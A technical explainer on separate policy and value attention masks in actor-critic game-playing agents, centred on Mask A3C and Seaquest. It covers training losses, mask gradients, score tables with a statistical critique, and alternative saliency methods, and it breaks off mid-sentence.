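# Separate Policy and Value Attention Masks in Actor-Critic Agents

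## Actors, critics and maps of what an agent looks at

Some programs that learn to play video games or control robots from images produce two heat maps for each image, one for the actor, which chooses the next action, and one for the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built both maps into a game-playing agent called Mask-Attention A3C (Mask A3C) and interpreted them as visual explanations of its decisions.

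A deep neural network uses an enormous number of learned parameters to turn an image into an action, and nobody can read the reason for the action from those parameters. Attention maps are appealing because anyone can look at a heat map. Whether they draw the right conclusion depends on what the actor and the critic each compute, and on where in the network the map is located.

### Seaquest as a learning problem

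Seaquest is a 1983 Atari 2600 game, one of several dozen on which researchers train learning agents. The player steers a submarine, torpedoes enemy submarines and sharks (which Itaya and colleagues call fish), and picks up divers. A gauge at the bottom of the screen shows the remaining oxygen, which falls at a constant rate. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* documentation page for the research version, an enemy is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50, and the submarine blows up if it doesn't surface before its oxygen runs out.

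Surfacing refills the oxygen tank, but the agent loses a diver if it surfaces with one to five aboard, and a life if it surfaces with none. Surfacing with all six earns a bonus for the remaining oxygen. A shark just ahead of the submarine therefore matters almost at once, while the oxygen gauge matters over a longer period, and the right response to a low gauge often earns no points immediately.

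Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning to which these agents belong, models play as a loop. At time step $t$ the agent receives a *state* $s_t$, which in Atari work is usually the image on the screen, and chooses an *action* $a_t$. The game then returns the next state and a *reward* $r_t$, a single number that here is the points just scored. In the Farama Foundation's version, Seaquest has 18 possible actions (doing nothing, firing, moving in eight directions, and moving in each direction while firing). Itaya and colleagues list six for their agent.

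The agent's goal is to collect reward over time, and there is a standard way to add it up. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced A3C, the algorithm that Mask A3C modifies. They define the *return* from time $t$ as

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the *discount* $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. They set it to 0.99. At that setting a 20-point shark that the agent will hit 100 steps from now adds about 7.3 points to the present return, and one 500 steps away adds about 0.13. Their agents also repeated each action for four frames, and an Atari console draws about 60 frames a second, so 100 steps is less than seven seconds of play. The "future reward" that a critic estimates is mostly the reward of the next several seconds.

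A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives a probability to each action in a given state. The *state value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it keeps following $\pi$, so it depends on the policy as well as the state. For a policy that never surfaces, an image with a nearly empty gauge has a low value, because the submarine is about to explode. For a policy that reliably surfaces in time, the same image could have almost as high a value as one with a full gauge.

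One more quantity connects the two. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ once and following the policy afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is

$$A(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

or how much better the action is than what the policy would collect on average from that state. When oxygen is low and there is still time to reach the surface, "up" should have a positive advantage and "down" a negative one.

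### How A3C trains an actor and a critic

The name stands for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. The agent plays for up to five steps, adds up the discounted rewards it received, and lets the critic's own estimate stand in for everything after that:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}).$$

If the game ended within those steps, the last term is zero. Training then adjusts the network to reduce two losses, which in their simplest form are

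$$L_{\text{actor}} = -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\bigl[\hat R_t - V(s_t)\bigr]$$

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \bigl[\hat R_t - V(s_t)\bigr]^2.$$

Both losses contain the same bracket, an estimate of the advantage, which the actor's loss treats as a fixed number. Suppose the critic's value estimate is 105 for the current image and 100 for the image five steps later, and the submarine hits one shark on the third step. The new estimate $\hat R_t$ is then about 114.7, so the bracket is 9.7. Reducing the actor's loss makes the action just taken more probable in similar states, and reducing the critic's loss moves its estimate for the current image up from 105 towards 114.7. If the bracket were negative, both changes would go the other way.

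Subtracting $V$ makes the update less noisy. Mnih and colleagues note that the older method, which scales the update by the raw return, also points in the right direction on average, but with much more noise. A screen full of easy targets yields many points almost whatever the submarine does, and subtracting $V$ stops the actor from crediting its latest move with points it would have scored anyway. Mnih and colleagues also added a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the agent does not settle on one way of playing too early.

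"Asynchronous" refers to how the experience comes in. Successive frames of one game look nearly alike, so updates from a single game tend to push the network in the same direction. Mnih and colleagues ran 16 learners on one machine, each with its own copy of the game. Each learner applied its updates to a shared set of parameters without waiting for the others. Because the copies are at different points of play, the updates are less alike and training is steadier. A3C with 16 learners also reached a fixed score 12.5 times as quickly as with one, averaged over seven games.

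A2C is closely related to A3C. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes A3C as a parallel implementation of A2C, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Transportation Research* (2020) describes A2C as the synchronous variant of A3C. The difference between the two algorithms hardly matters for heat maps, since both use the advantage to train an actor and a critic.

**The critic does not choose actions.** In the A3C algorithm, the agent draws every action from the policy, both during and after training. The critic's estimate enters only the losses, so it is not used once training stops. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this to train a simulated drone to chase another one. The drone's policy received only its camera image and its previous action, while the critic received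 the states of both drones and a label for the evader's flight pattern. A real drone would not have the critic's information in flight, but it would not need it, because the critic is "not needed at execution".

If the critic's output layer in a trained Seaquest agent were scrambled halfway through a game, the submarine would behave just as before. The critic affects play only through its role in training, where it supplies the advantage estimates the actor learns from and helps shape any layers the two share.

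### From pixels to two outputs

Those common layers are mostly convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds to the patch at each position. The result is a *feature map*, a grid with a vector (a list of numbers) at each location. The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues begins with 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, followed by 32 filters of 4 by 4 that move two cells at a time. These layers turn an 84 by 84 pixel image into a 20 by 20 grid and then a 9 by 9 grid. Each location in the smaller grid holds 32 numbers computed from a 20 by 20 pixel patch of the screen.

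A heat map made on such a grid would have 81 cells. Software stretches it over the full screen for display, and the resulting smooth patches can look much more precise than the underlying numbers.

A fully connected layer of 256 units follows the convolutional layers. Each unit combines numbers from every location, so the output is no longer a grid. The network then splits into a softmax, which turns scores into action probabilities that sum to one, and a single number for the state value. Everything before the split is the *shared trunk*. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used much the same layout, with one final layer that has a unit for each action and one extra unit for the value. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes Atari agents with a similar layout, which has three convolutional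 layers, one fully connected layer of 512 units, and then a policy output and a value output.

This standard layout can't have separate built-in maps for the actor and the critic, because both take the same few hundred numbers as input, and the network has already mixed the locations together in those numbers. An agent with a separate mask for each output has to split into two branches earlier, while the features still form a grid. Mask A3C does this by giving each branch its own convolutional layer.

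A single frame shows where a shark is but not which way it is swimming. Greydanus and colleagues make the same point about the velocity of a ball. A *recurrent* layer lets the agent use information from earlier frames by keeping a set of numbers from one time step to the next and updating them with each new frame. The usual choice is an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer. Mnih and colleagues tested A3C with and without an LSTM on 57 Atari games. On a scale where 100% is human performance, the LSTM raised the mean score from 497% to 623% but slightly lowered the median, from 117% to 113%.

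On Seaquest, adding the LSTM lowered the score from 2,355 to 1,326. Both scores are low compared with the 39,097 reached by prioritized DQN, an algorithm that learns action values and has no separate actor. Plain A3C is a weak baseline on this game, so a modified version can beat it and still score poorly.

An ordinary LSTM also stores its memory as a plain list, without locations. Itaya and colleagues therefore used a convolutional LSTM, which keeps the memory in a grid so that a mask can still act on it. But the features at each location also carry traces of earlier frames, so a bright spot on the map could reflect something that was there a moment ago.

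### Built-in maps and maps computed afterwards

A mask like the one in Mask A3C is part of the network. On every forward pass (a run from image to output), a branch computes a grid $M$ of numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies its feature map by it, $F' = F \cdot M$, so the mask changes the branch's output. A *saliency map* is computed outside the network after training and does not change the agent. Gradient saliency maps score each pixel by how steeply an output would change with a tiny change in that pixel. Perturbation saliency maps score each region by how much an output changes when someone alters the region, for instance by blurring it, as Greydanus and colleagues did.

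The Greydanus method compares the network's output on the original image with its output on the blurred one. This takes two forward passes and no back-propagation (the backward pass that computes gradients), so Itaya and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the maps require it. The method also gives separate maps for the actor and the critic, even though both outputs come from one trunk and one final layer. Separate maps therefore do not require separate masks, and a pair of saliency maps can be used to check a pair of masks.

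Suppose a Seaquest agent has a mask on each branch, and in some frame the policy mask highlights an approaching shark while the value mask highlights the oxygen gauge. This might suggest that the agent is dodging the shark while monitoring its oxygen. There is some reason to expect the actor and critic to use different information. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) points out that typical designs give them a single representation even though they have different objectives. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two extract different kinds of information when they have separate networks.

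Neither the policy loss nor the value loss in A3C contains a term that rewards a mask for marking the regions its output depends on. Training adjusts each mask in whatever way helps to reduce the losses. A bright cell only lets features through to later layers, which may give them almost no weight. The two masks might also differ because their branches started with different random initial weights. It is therefore unclear what a difference between the maps shows, or how to find out.

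## Building and training an agent with a policy mask and a value mask

Most of the mask design in Mask A3C, a game-playing agent, comes from earlier work on image classifiers, which identify the object in a photograph. In that work, three of the agent's five designers, at Chubu University in Japan, helped build a heat map into the classifiers.

### An attention map inside an image classifier

*Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2019) builds on class activation mapping (CAM), an older way of showing where a classifier finds evidence for a class. A CAM network produces a stack of grids, averages each grid over all locations, and uses a last layer to turn the averages into class scores. Multiplying each grid by that layer's weight for "owl" and adding the results gives a heat map for owls. But some networks have to give up their usual final layers to use CAM. On ImageNet,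 a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, switching to CAM raised the error rate of a version of VGGNet, a standard classifier, from 26.24% to 27.42%.

Fukui and colleagues kept every layer of an existing classifier and put the CAM-like part in a side branch. They split the classifier in two at some layer. The lower part, the feature extractor, turns the image into a feature map $g$, and the upper part, the perception branch, gives the final answer. The new *attention branch* sits between them and computes $K$ grids, one for each of the $K$ classes. It averages each grid over locations to make its own class prediction. It also merges the $K$ grids into one with a 1×1 convolution, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers at each location, using the same weights everywhere. A sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, then maps each cell to a value between 0 and 1, which gives the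 attention map $M$.

The map goes back into the network by multiplication. Fukui and colleagues tried two versions, which apply to every channel $c$ of the feature map:

$$g'_c = M \cdot g_c \qquad\text{or}\qquad g'_c = (1 + M)\cdot g_c.$$

The perception branch then classifies the image from $g'$. The training loss is $L = L_{\text{att}} + L_{\text{per}}$, where each term penalises one branch for giving the correct label a low probability. Because of $L_{\text{att}}$, the $K$ grids that make up the map have to be good enough to classify the image by themselves. Only the weights that merge these grids into one learn from $L_{\text{per}}$ alone. Fukui and colleagues presented the supervision from $L_{\text{att}}$ as an advance on earlier attention mechanisms, which had learned their weights without it.

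The map also made the classifiers more accurate. On the VGGNet that CAM had made worse, the attention branch lowered the error to 25.55%. Fukui and colleagues also tested another classifier, ResNet, at five depths on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Both formulas had lower error than the unmodified network at every depth, and the $(1+M)$ version was more accurate than the $M$ version at four of the five. At the greatest depth, 110 layers, the error was 24.14% with no map, 23.28% with $M$ and 22.82% with $1+M$.

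Fukui and colleagues preferred $1+M$ because it keeps dim regions from fading to zero. That is a disadvantage for someone reading the map, because the multiplier runs from 1 to 2 and even the darkest location passes on its features at full strength. Mask A3C uses the plain product, so a location where $M$ is close to zero passes on almost nothing.

When Fukui and colleagues trained a single classifier to recognise several facial attributes, they gave each attribute its own attention map, reasoning that one map cannot focus on different places for different tasks. A similar argument applies to an actor-critic agent, which has to both choose an action and estimate a value.

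### From classifier to game player

In a classifier, $L_{\text{att}}$ depends on images that people have labelled. It has no direct counterpart in a game-playing agent, because nobody gives the agent the correct action or the true state value. *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* describes one way to get labels, which is to attach an attention branch to a trained agent and train the branch to reproduce the agent's own choices.

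Mask A3C leaves out the branch's own prediction and the loss for that prediction, keeping only the 1×1 convolution, the sigmoid and the multiplication. Its masks are therefore the unsupervised kind of attention that Fukui and colleagues had set out to improve on, and training doesn't require a mask to predict well by itself.

In *Visual explanation using Attention mechanism in A3C*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2020) used a single mask, applied to the policy branch. They compared scores on Atari games and checked the attention map by changing the attended region and recording the score again. A 2021 version added the value mask, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this two-mask network.

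### The 2021 network, layer by layer

The input is one grey image of the game screen, shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. Three convolutional layers, with 32, 32 and 64 channels, turn it into feature maps. These go into the convolutional LSTM (ConvLSTM), which also has 64 channels.

An LSTM keeps a memory $C_t$ and produces an output $H_t$ from it at every time step. Leaving out constant terms, the convolutional kind computes

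$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_x * X_t + W_h * H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t).$$

Here $X_t$ is the new feature map, $*$ is convolution and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The layer computes the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ from $X_t$ and $H_{t-1}$. These grids of numbers between 0 and 1 set, in order, how much old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much to output.

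An ordinary LSTM uses full matrices instead of filters, so each number in its memory can mix information from the whole screen, and a mask over those numbers would not correspond to regions of the screen. In the ConvLSTM, $X_t$, $C_t$ and $H_t$ all remain grids. Lovering (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, relied on the same property when rebuilding another attention-based agent, which reads its ConvLSTM features location by location.

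The grid remains, but its cells may stop matching positions on the screen exactly. If the filters $W_h$ are wider than one cell, information can move to neighbouring cells at every time step. After a few dozen steps, a cell near the top of the grid may contain information about something that was at the bottom.

The ConvLSTM's output is the last thing the two branches have in common. Each branch applies its own convolution with 32 output channels, followed by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. This gives a policy feature map $F_p$ and a value feature map $F_v$. Each branch also has a 1×1 convolution and a sigmoid that produce its mask. The masks then multiply the features:

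$$F'_p = M_p \cdot F_p, \qquad F'_v = M_v \cdot F_v.$$

Each branch ends in a single fully connected layer. This layer has one unit per action in the policy branch, where it is followed by a softmax, and one unit in the value branch.

Itaya and colleagues give the size of the mask's layer as "1×1×# of channels", which is ambiguous in a way that affects how to read the maps. It could mean a filter that spans all the input channels and produces one number per location, as in the Attention Branch Network, or a layer with as many outputs as there are feature channels, so that every channel gets its own mask. The first reading fits the group's earlier design and the single heat map they show for each branch.

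If the mask has several channels, drawing it as a single heat map requires averaging them or taking their maximum. With averaging, a location could look dim even though one important channel passes through at full strength. The group has released its code, and anyone rebuilding the agent should take the channel count from there.

### Masking four cells by hand

A made-up example shows what the multiplication does and how a heat map can mislead. The grid has four cells and two feature channels, and the mask has one channel. The mask's 1×1 convolution gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, then subtracts 1. For simplicity, the convolution takes as input the same features that the mask multiplies.

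| What the cell covers | Features $F$ | Mask input $z$ | Mask $M=\sigma(z)$ | Masked features $F'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | (4, 0) | 3 | 0.95 | (3.81, 0) |
| Open water | (1, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | (0.27, 0.27) |
| Submarine | (2, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | (1.00, 0.50) |
| Oxygen gauge | (0, 3) | −4 | 0.02 | (0, 0.05) |

How much an object adds to an action's score depends on the output layer's weights as well as the mask. In the heat map, the shark is bright and the gauge is almost black, with a mask value about 50 times lower. Suppose the output layer's score for "up" gives the shark's first feature a weight of 0.1 and the gauge's second feature a weight of 10. The shark then adds 0.38 to the score, and the gauge adds 0.54.

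Mask A3C offers an unusually easy remedy. Only one linear layer comes after the mask, so the score of action $a$ splits exactly into one part per cell:

$$\text{score}(a) = b_a + \sum_{ij} M_{ij}\, u_{ij}(a), \qquad u_{ij}(a) = w_{ij}(a)\cdot F_{ij}.$$

Here $w_{ij}(a)$ holds the output weights for cell $ij$, and $b_a$ is a constant. The usual heat map shows only $M_{ij}$, but the cell adds $M_{ij}\,u_{ij}(a)$ to the score. The network computes everything needed for this product in the same forward pass. The state value can be split in the same way.

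For the policy, the useful quantity is the difference between two actions' scores, such as "up" minus "down". A cell that adds 5 to every action's score doesn't change the policy, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A builder who wants to know why the submarine surfaced would learn more from a map of these differences than from the mask.

### Where a cell lies on the screen

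Even an exact contribution belongs to a cell in the grid, and stretching the grid over the full screen can draw that cell in the wrong place. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, worked out how far this puts the map from the pixels behind it. Take filters $L$ pixels wide that move $S$ pixels at a time over an image $W$ pixels wide. For a pixel $l$ places into the window of column $m$ (counting from 0), their formula for the horizontal displacement comes to

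$$D = mS(1-k) + l\left(1 - k\frac{S}{L}\right), \qquad k = \frac{W}{W+S-L}.$$

For example, the two convolutional layers in the A3C network of Mnih and colleagues together act like one filter 20 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time over an 84-pixel image, so $k = 7/6$ and the displacement is $-\tfrac{4}{3}m + \tfrac{8}{15}l$. In the leftmost column, a pixel at the far edge of the window lies almost 11 pixels from where the stretched map puts it, about an eighth of the screen's width. Mask A3C has more convolutions between the image and its masks, and each one with filters wider than a cell enlarges the patch of the image that each mask cell depends on.

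Overlapping windows also let several cells respond to the same shark. The branch may still use the shark when the cell on top of it is dark, because the shark's features may get through at a neighbouring cell.

If the filters don't overlap, $S = L$ and the displacement is zero, so Pham and Cangelosi put non-overlapping filters first and compute the mask from those. Such filters make learning less efficient, so ordinary overlapping layers follow the mask. They also applied this design to A3C, placing the mask before the memory rather than after it, which lets the agent use an ordinary LSTM instead of a ConvLSTM.

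Pham and Cangelosi's mask comes so early in the network that it serves both the actor and the critic, so the two don't get separate masks. Brightness also means something different than in Mask A3C, because Pham and Cangelosi use a softmax over all locations. The cells share a fixed total, so one can only get brighter if others get darker. Mask A3C uses sigmoids, so every cell could be near 1 at once.

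### Which loss trains which mask

A3C trains the actor and the critic with different losses. The policy mask is used to compute the action probabilities but not the state value, so its weights receive gradients only from the actor's loss and the bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. The value mask's weights receive gradients only from the critic's loss. All layers up to and including the ConvLSTM receive both sets of gradients.

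The split into cells makes it possible to write down how training pushes on each mask. Let $\delta = \hat R_t - V(s_t)$ be the bracket that appears in both losses, and let $u_{ij}$ be what cell $ij$ would add to the state value if its mask were 1. Training pushes the value mask at that cell by

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{critic}}}{\partial M_{v,ij}} = 2\,\delta\, u_{ij}.$$

In the Seaquest example from the previous section, the critic's estimate was too low and $\delta$ was 9.7. A cell with $u_{ij} = 0.5$ gets a push of +9.7 and becomes brighter, while a cell with $u_{ij} = -0.5$ gets a push of −9.7 and becomes darker. Both changes raise the estimate.

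For the policy mask, leaving the bonus aside, the push is

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{actor}}}{\partial M_{p,ij}} = \delta\,\Bigl[u_{ij}(a_t) - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s_t)\,u_{ij}(b)\Bigr].$$

The term in square brackets compares what the cell adds to the chosen action with what it adds to the average action. If the chosen action turns out better than expected, cells that added more to it than to the average action become brighter.

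Both formulas give zero for a cell that makes no difference, so nothing directly darkens an irrelevant cell. Its brightness depends on the weights of the 1×1 convolution, which are the same at every location. If those weights brighten one patch of water because a shark often passes there, they will also brighten other patches with similar features, so a region may be bright only because it resembles a useful one.

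The two masks have separate gradients, but they are not independent. The critic's loss changes the shared trunk, and the network computes the policy mask from the trunk's features. The critic also supplies $\delta$, which sets the direction and size of every update to the policy mask. Mask A3C shares fewer layers than the standard layout, but its two masks still use the same features.

Itaya and colleagues also trained two single-mask variants, Policy Mask A3C and Value Mask A3C. Since the critic is not used to choose actions, a value mask can affect the score only through training.

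### Training and scores

Itaya and colleagues trained each agent with 35 parallel workers for $10^8$ steps in total, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a discount factor of 0.99. An episode ended when the game ended or when it reached a step limit, which is 10,000 in one copy of their paper and $10^8$ in another. The second number is probably a misprint, because it equals the length of the whole training run.

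The baseline, labeled A3C, is the same network without the masks. It differs from the original A3C because it includes the ConvLSTM and the branch convolutions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the masks well. The masks also add few parameters, at most 65 for a mask with one channel.

For each game and each variant, Itaya and colleagues trained five agents, kept the one with the highest average score, and reported its average over 100 episodes.

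| Game | No mask | Policy mask | Value mask | Both masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 662.0 | 595.8 | 606.9 | 640.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,573.3 | 4,833.8 | 4,044.5 | 5,314.1 |
| Space Invaders | 18,531.8 | 19,102.8 | 18,537.8 | 19,212.5 |
| Beamrider | 28,341.1 | 28,495.3 | 28,205.7 | 27,671.1 |
| Fishing Derby | 32.1 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 34.3 |
| Seaquest | 2,728.2 | 2,784.0 | 2,786.4 | 6,701.9 |

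With both masks, the agent scored almost two and a half times the baseline in Seaquest, 16% above it in Ms. Pac-Man and about 4% above it in Space Invaders, but 3% below it in Breakout and 2% below it in Beamrider. A policy mask alone beat the baseline in five of the six games, though by only 0.5% in Beamrider and 2% in Seaquest. A value mask alone lowered the score by 12% in Ms. Pac-Man and made almost no difference in Space Invaders and Beamrider.

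Itaya and colleagues offer an explanation for each game. They argue that a mask could add little in Breakout because the game is simple and all four agents reached its maximum of 864 points at least once. In Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, the agent has to deal with enemies, which a policy mask can emphasise, and in Fishing Derby the mask can emphasise the nearest fish. Beamrider also has enemies, but the ones to shoot look like the ones to avoid, so a mask that highlights both doesn't help the agent tell them apart.

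These explanations are plausible, but Itaya and colleagues came up with them after seeing the scores. An explanation such as "the agent must deal with enemies" would also have predicted a gain in Beamrider. An experiment could test their explanation for Beamrider, for instance by recolouring one kind of enemy and retraining. If lookalike enemies are the obstacle, the masked agent should then outscore the baseline.

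The way they picked the agents is a larger problem. Averaging over 100 episodes removes most of the random variation between games, but not the variation between training runs, which can be large even for the same algorithm. If a method's final scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of five runs is on average about $1.16\sigma$ above the method's true mean. This raises the scores in all four columns, but it favors methods with more erratic training, which can score higher without having a better average.

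Comparing the best of five runs is also noisy. For two equally good methods, the gap between their best runs has a standard deviation of about $0.95\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single run's score, against $0.63\sigma$ for the gap between their five-run averages. The table does not report $\sigma$. Differences of a few per cent, which make up most of the table, could easily be chance.

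Choosing favourable runs was not unusual at the time. Mnih and colleagues, for example, averaged the best five of 50 experiments with different learning rates to draw their learning curves for asynchronous methods.

The Seaquest result is too large to be this kind of noise. Itaya and colleagues say that only the agent with two masks learned to refill its oxygen, and that it did so because the masks can emphasise the oxygen gauge. The scores support the first claim. For each of the other three agents, the best of 100 games was at most 36 points above its average, which suggests that nearly every game ended in the same way, as it would if the submarine always ran out of air. The agent with two masks averaged 6,702 and once reached 17,150.

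The masks may not have caused the difference. Since surfacing often earns nothing and can lose a life, an agent may need to try it at the right moment by chance to learn it. Suppose that the masks have no effect and that any single run has a 5% chance of learning to surface. The best of five runs would then have a 23% chance of being one that learned to surface. If four such methods were compared, exactly one would appear to have learned it in 42% of experiments, and that one would be the two-mask method in about one experiment in ten.

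That is not enough to dismiss the result, but the number of runs that learned to surface, out of five for each method, would be much more informative than the best score. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the single-mask results. A policy mask can emphasise the gauge without a value mask, yet Policy Mask A3C scored only 2,784. If the two masks do work together, the critic's better estimates during training must be part of the reason, and the score table can't show that.

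Itaya and colleagues concluded only that scores improve with a mask on the policy branch. Even this rests mainly on one selected run each of Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Fishing Derby. The Seaquest score of 6,702 is still far below prioritized DQN's. The evidence that the masks did little harm is stronger, so a builder can add them to get the attention maps and expect roughly the same level of play.

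### A loss for the masks themselves

The 2021 losses do not penalize high mask values in irrelevant cells. To address this, *Mask-Attention A3C* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2024) added the Mask-attention Loss, which is meant to teach the agent to ignore parts of the image that have no bearing on its decisions.

The simplest way to pursue that aim (their own formula may be more elaborate) is to charge for brightness, by adding

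$$L_{\text{mask}} = \lambda \sum_{ij} M_{ij}$$

to the training loss for each mask. Every cell then feels a constant push of size $\lambda$ towards darkness, and it stays bright only if the actor's or the critic's loss pushes back. A patch of empty water that used to feel no push at all would fade. In the resulting map, a bright cell has at least paid for itself during training.

If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is too large, the mask darkens cells that the agent needs, and the score falls. The network can also lower the penalty without becoming more selective. If training halves every mask value and doubles the weights of the output layer, the actions and values stay the same while the penalty drops by half. Limiting the size of the output weights makes this harder. Comparing cells within one frame is also safer than treating a fixed brightness as "attended".

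A mask can be tied more directly to the agent's behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports that Yang and colleagues (2024) generate masks by comparing the reward the policy earns from the state combined with the mask to the reward it earns from the original state. Their mask has to preserve what the agent needs to earn reward, whereas a penalty on brightness only encourages the agent to keep the mask dim.

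Itaya and colleagues evaluated the 2024 agent on Atari games and a robot-manipulation task. In 2021 they had named robot control as future work because games are easy to analyse by eye. They report that the masks made the agent's decisions easier to analyse in these tests, and that the new loss also helped.

Both findings concern how readable the maps are. A loss that removes stray bright patches will make almost any heat map easier to read, even if the remaining patches have little to do with how the arm moves. The paper also states that earlier methods had explained only the policy and not the state value, which overlooks the separate actor and critic maps of Greydanus and colleagues.

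In a user survey, also part of the 2024 work, people predicted what the agent would do, and Itaya and colleagues concluded that the masks are highly interpretable to users. Prediction is a more demanding test than asking people whether they like a map, and it is close to what an operator watching a robot would need. But people can often guess a sensible move from the scene alone, such as that a submarine with an empty gauge should go up. A correct prediction is therefore evidence for the masks only if people get it wrong without the mask, or with a mask taken from a different frame.

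## Other ways to get one map for actions and one for value

Mask A3C works only for an agent built and trained with its masks. Someone who already has a trained agent, or who prefers another algorithm, can get separate maps for actions and value in several other ways. These methods differ in how much they change the network and how closely they tie each map to one output.

### Gradients of each output

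A builder can make a gradient saliency map for any number $y$ that the network outputs, by giving each pixel $x_{ij}$ the score

$$S_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|.$$

One backward pass computes all of these derivatives, which together make up the Jacobian of $y$. The result is a value map if $y$ is the state value, or a map for a particular action if $y$ is that action's score.

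Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made such maps for a network of their own design. It uses Q-learning, which has no actor. A Q-learning agent estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of every action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The dueling network splits this estimate in two. After the shared convolutional layers, one stream of fully connected layers outputs a single number $V(s)$ and another outputs an advantage $A(s,a)$ for each of the $n$ actions. A last step combines them:

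$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} A(s,b).$$

Without the last term, the split between value and advantage would be arbitrary. A value of 100 with advantages of 5 and −5 gives the same action values, 105 and 95, as a value of 60 with advantages of 45 and 35. The value stream could output zero for every image, which would leave the value map blank without changing how the agent plays.

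Subtracting the mean advantage makes the split between $V$ and $A$ unique, but it also changes what the value stream computes. If you average both sides of the formula over all actions, the advantages cancel, so $V(s)$ is the average of the action values. Suppose a Seaquest submarine is almost out of oxygen, "up" is worth 50 points and the other 17 actions are worth nothing. For an agent that is about to go up, the state value is 50, but the value stream outputs 2.8. The value map therefore also reflects actions that the agent would never take. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that $V$ and $A$ lose their original meaning, but accepted this because it made training more stable.

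Only differences between actions matter for the advantage map, as for the action scores in Mask A3C, so the map should use the gradient of the difference between $A(s,a)$ and the mean advantage.

Gradient maps also work for actor-critic agents. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) presents separate Jacobian maps of the policy and the value for an agent that shoots monsters and collects medical kits. For the policy map, it is better to differentiate the scores that go into the softmax than the probabilities that come out, because a map of the probabilities would fade when the agent is most certain. If the agent gives "up" a probability of 99.9%, the derivative of that probability with respect to its score is only 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001.

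The main drawback of gradient maps is their image quality. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) judged that the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues are clearer than Jacobians but take a lot of computation. Gradients also don't show what would happen if a whole object, such as a shark, disappeared.

### Queries from the agent's memory

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built several maps into an actor-critic agent without deciding in advance what each map was for. Like Mask A3C, the agent begins with convolutional layers and a ConvLSTM. Its ConvLSTM outputs a 27 by 20 grid with 128 numbers at each location.

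The agent splits these numbers into a *key* of 8 and a *value* of 120 (which has nothing to do with the state value). It then appends the same 64 numbers, a fixed code for the location's position, to both. Further up, an ordinary LSTM holds the agent's memory. A small network turns the state of that LSTM at the previous time step into four *queries*, each of which drives one attention *head*. Head $n$ compares its query $q^n$ with the key $K_{ij}$ at every location and uses the result to average the values $V_{ij}$:

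$$A^n_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q^n \cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i'j'} \exp(q^n \cdot K_{i'j'})}, \qquad a^n = \sum_{ij} A^n_{ij} V_{ij}.$$

The weights $A^n$ sum to one over the 540 locations and form the heat map. The *answer* $a^n$ is a single list of 184 numbers that doesn't preserve the grid, so the values need a position code. Without one, the agent could learn from the answer that there is a shark, but little about where it is.

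The later layers receive only the four answers from the current image, 736 numbers in total, so the maps are a bottleneck. Mott and colleagues also reran trained agents on four games after setting every attention weight below a tenth of its head's peak to zero, and the scores stayed about the same. A dark area on these maps is therefore stronger evidence that the agent makes little use of that location than a dark area in Mask A3C, where a large output weight can make up for a small mask value.

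Nothing assigns a head to the policy or to the state value. All four answers go into one LSTM, which feeds both outputs, so the actor's loss and the critic's loss both train every head. To find out what the heads did, Mott and colleagues used the blur method. They let a trained agent play more than 200 normal frames, then fed it the last frame repeatedly, each time with a small blur at a different point. For each blurred image $X'$ they computed

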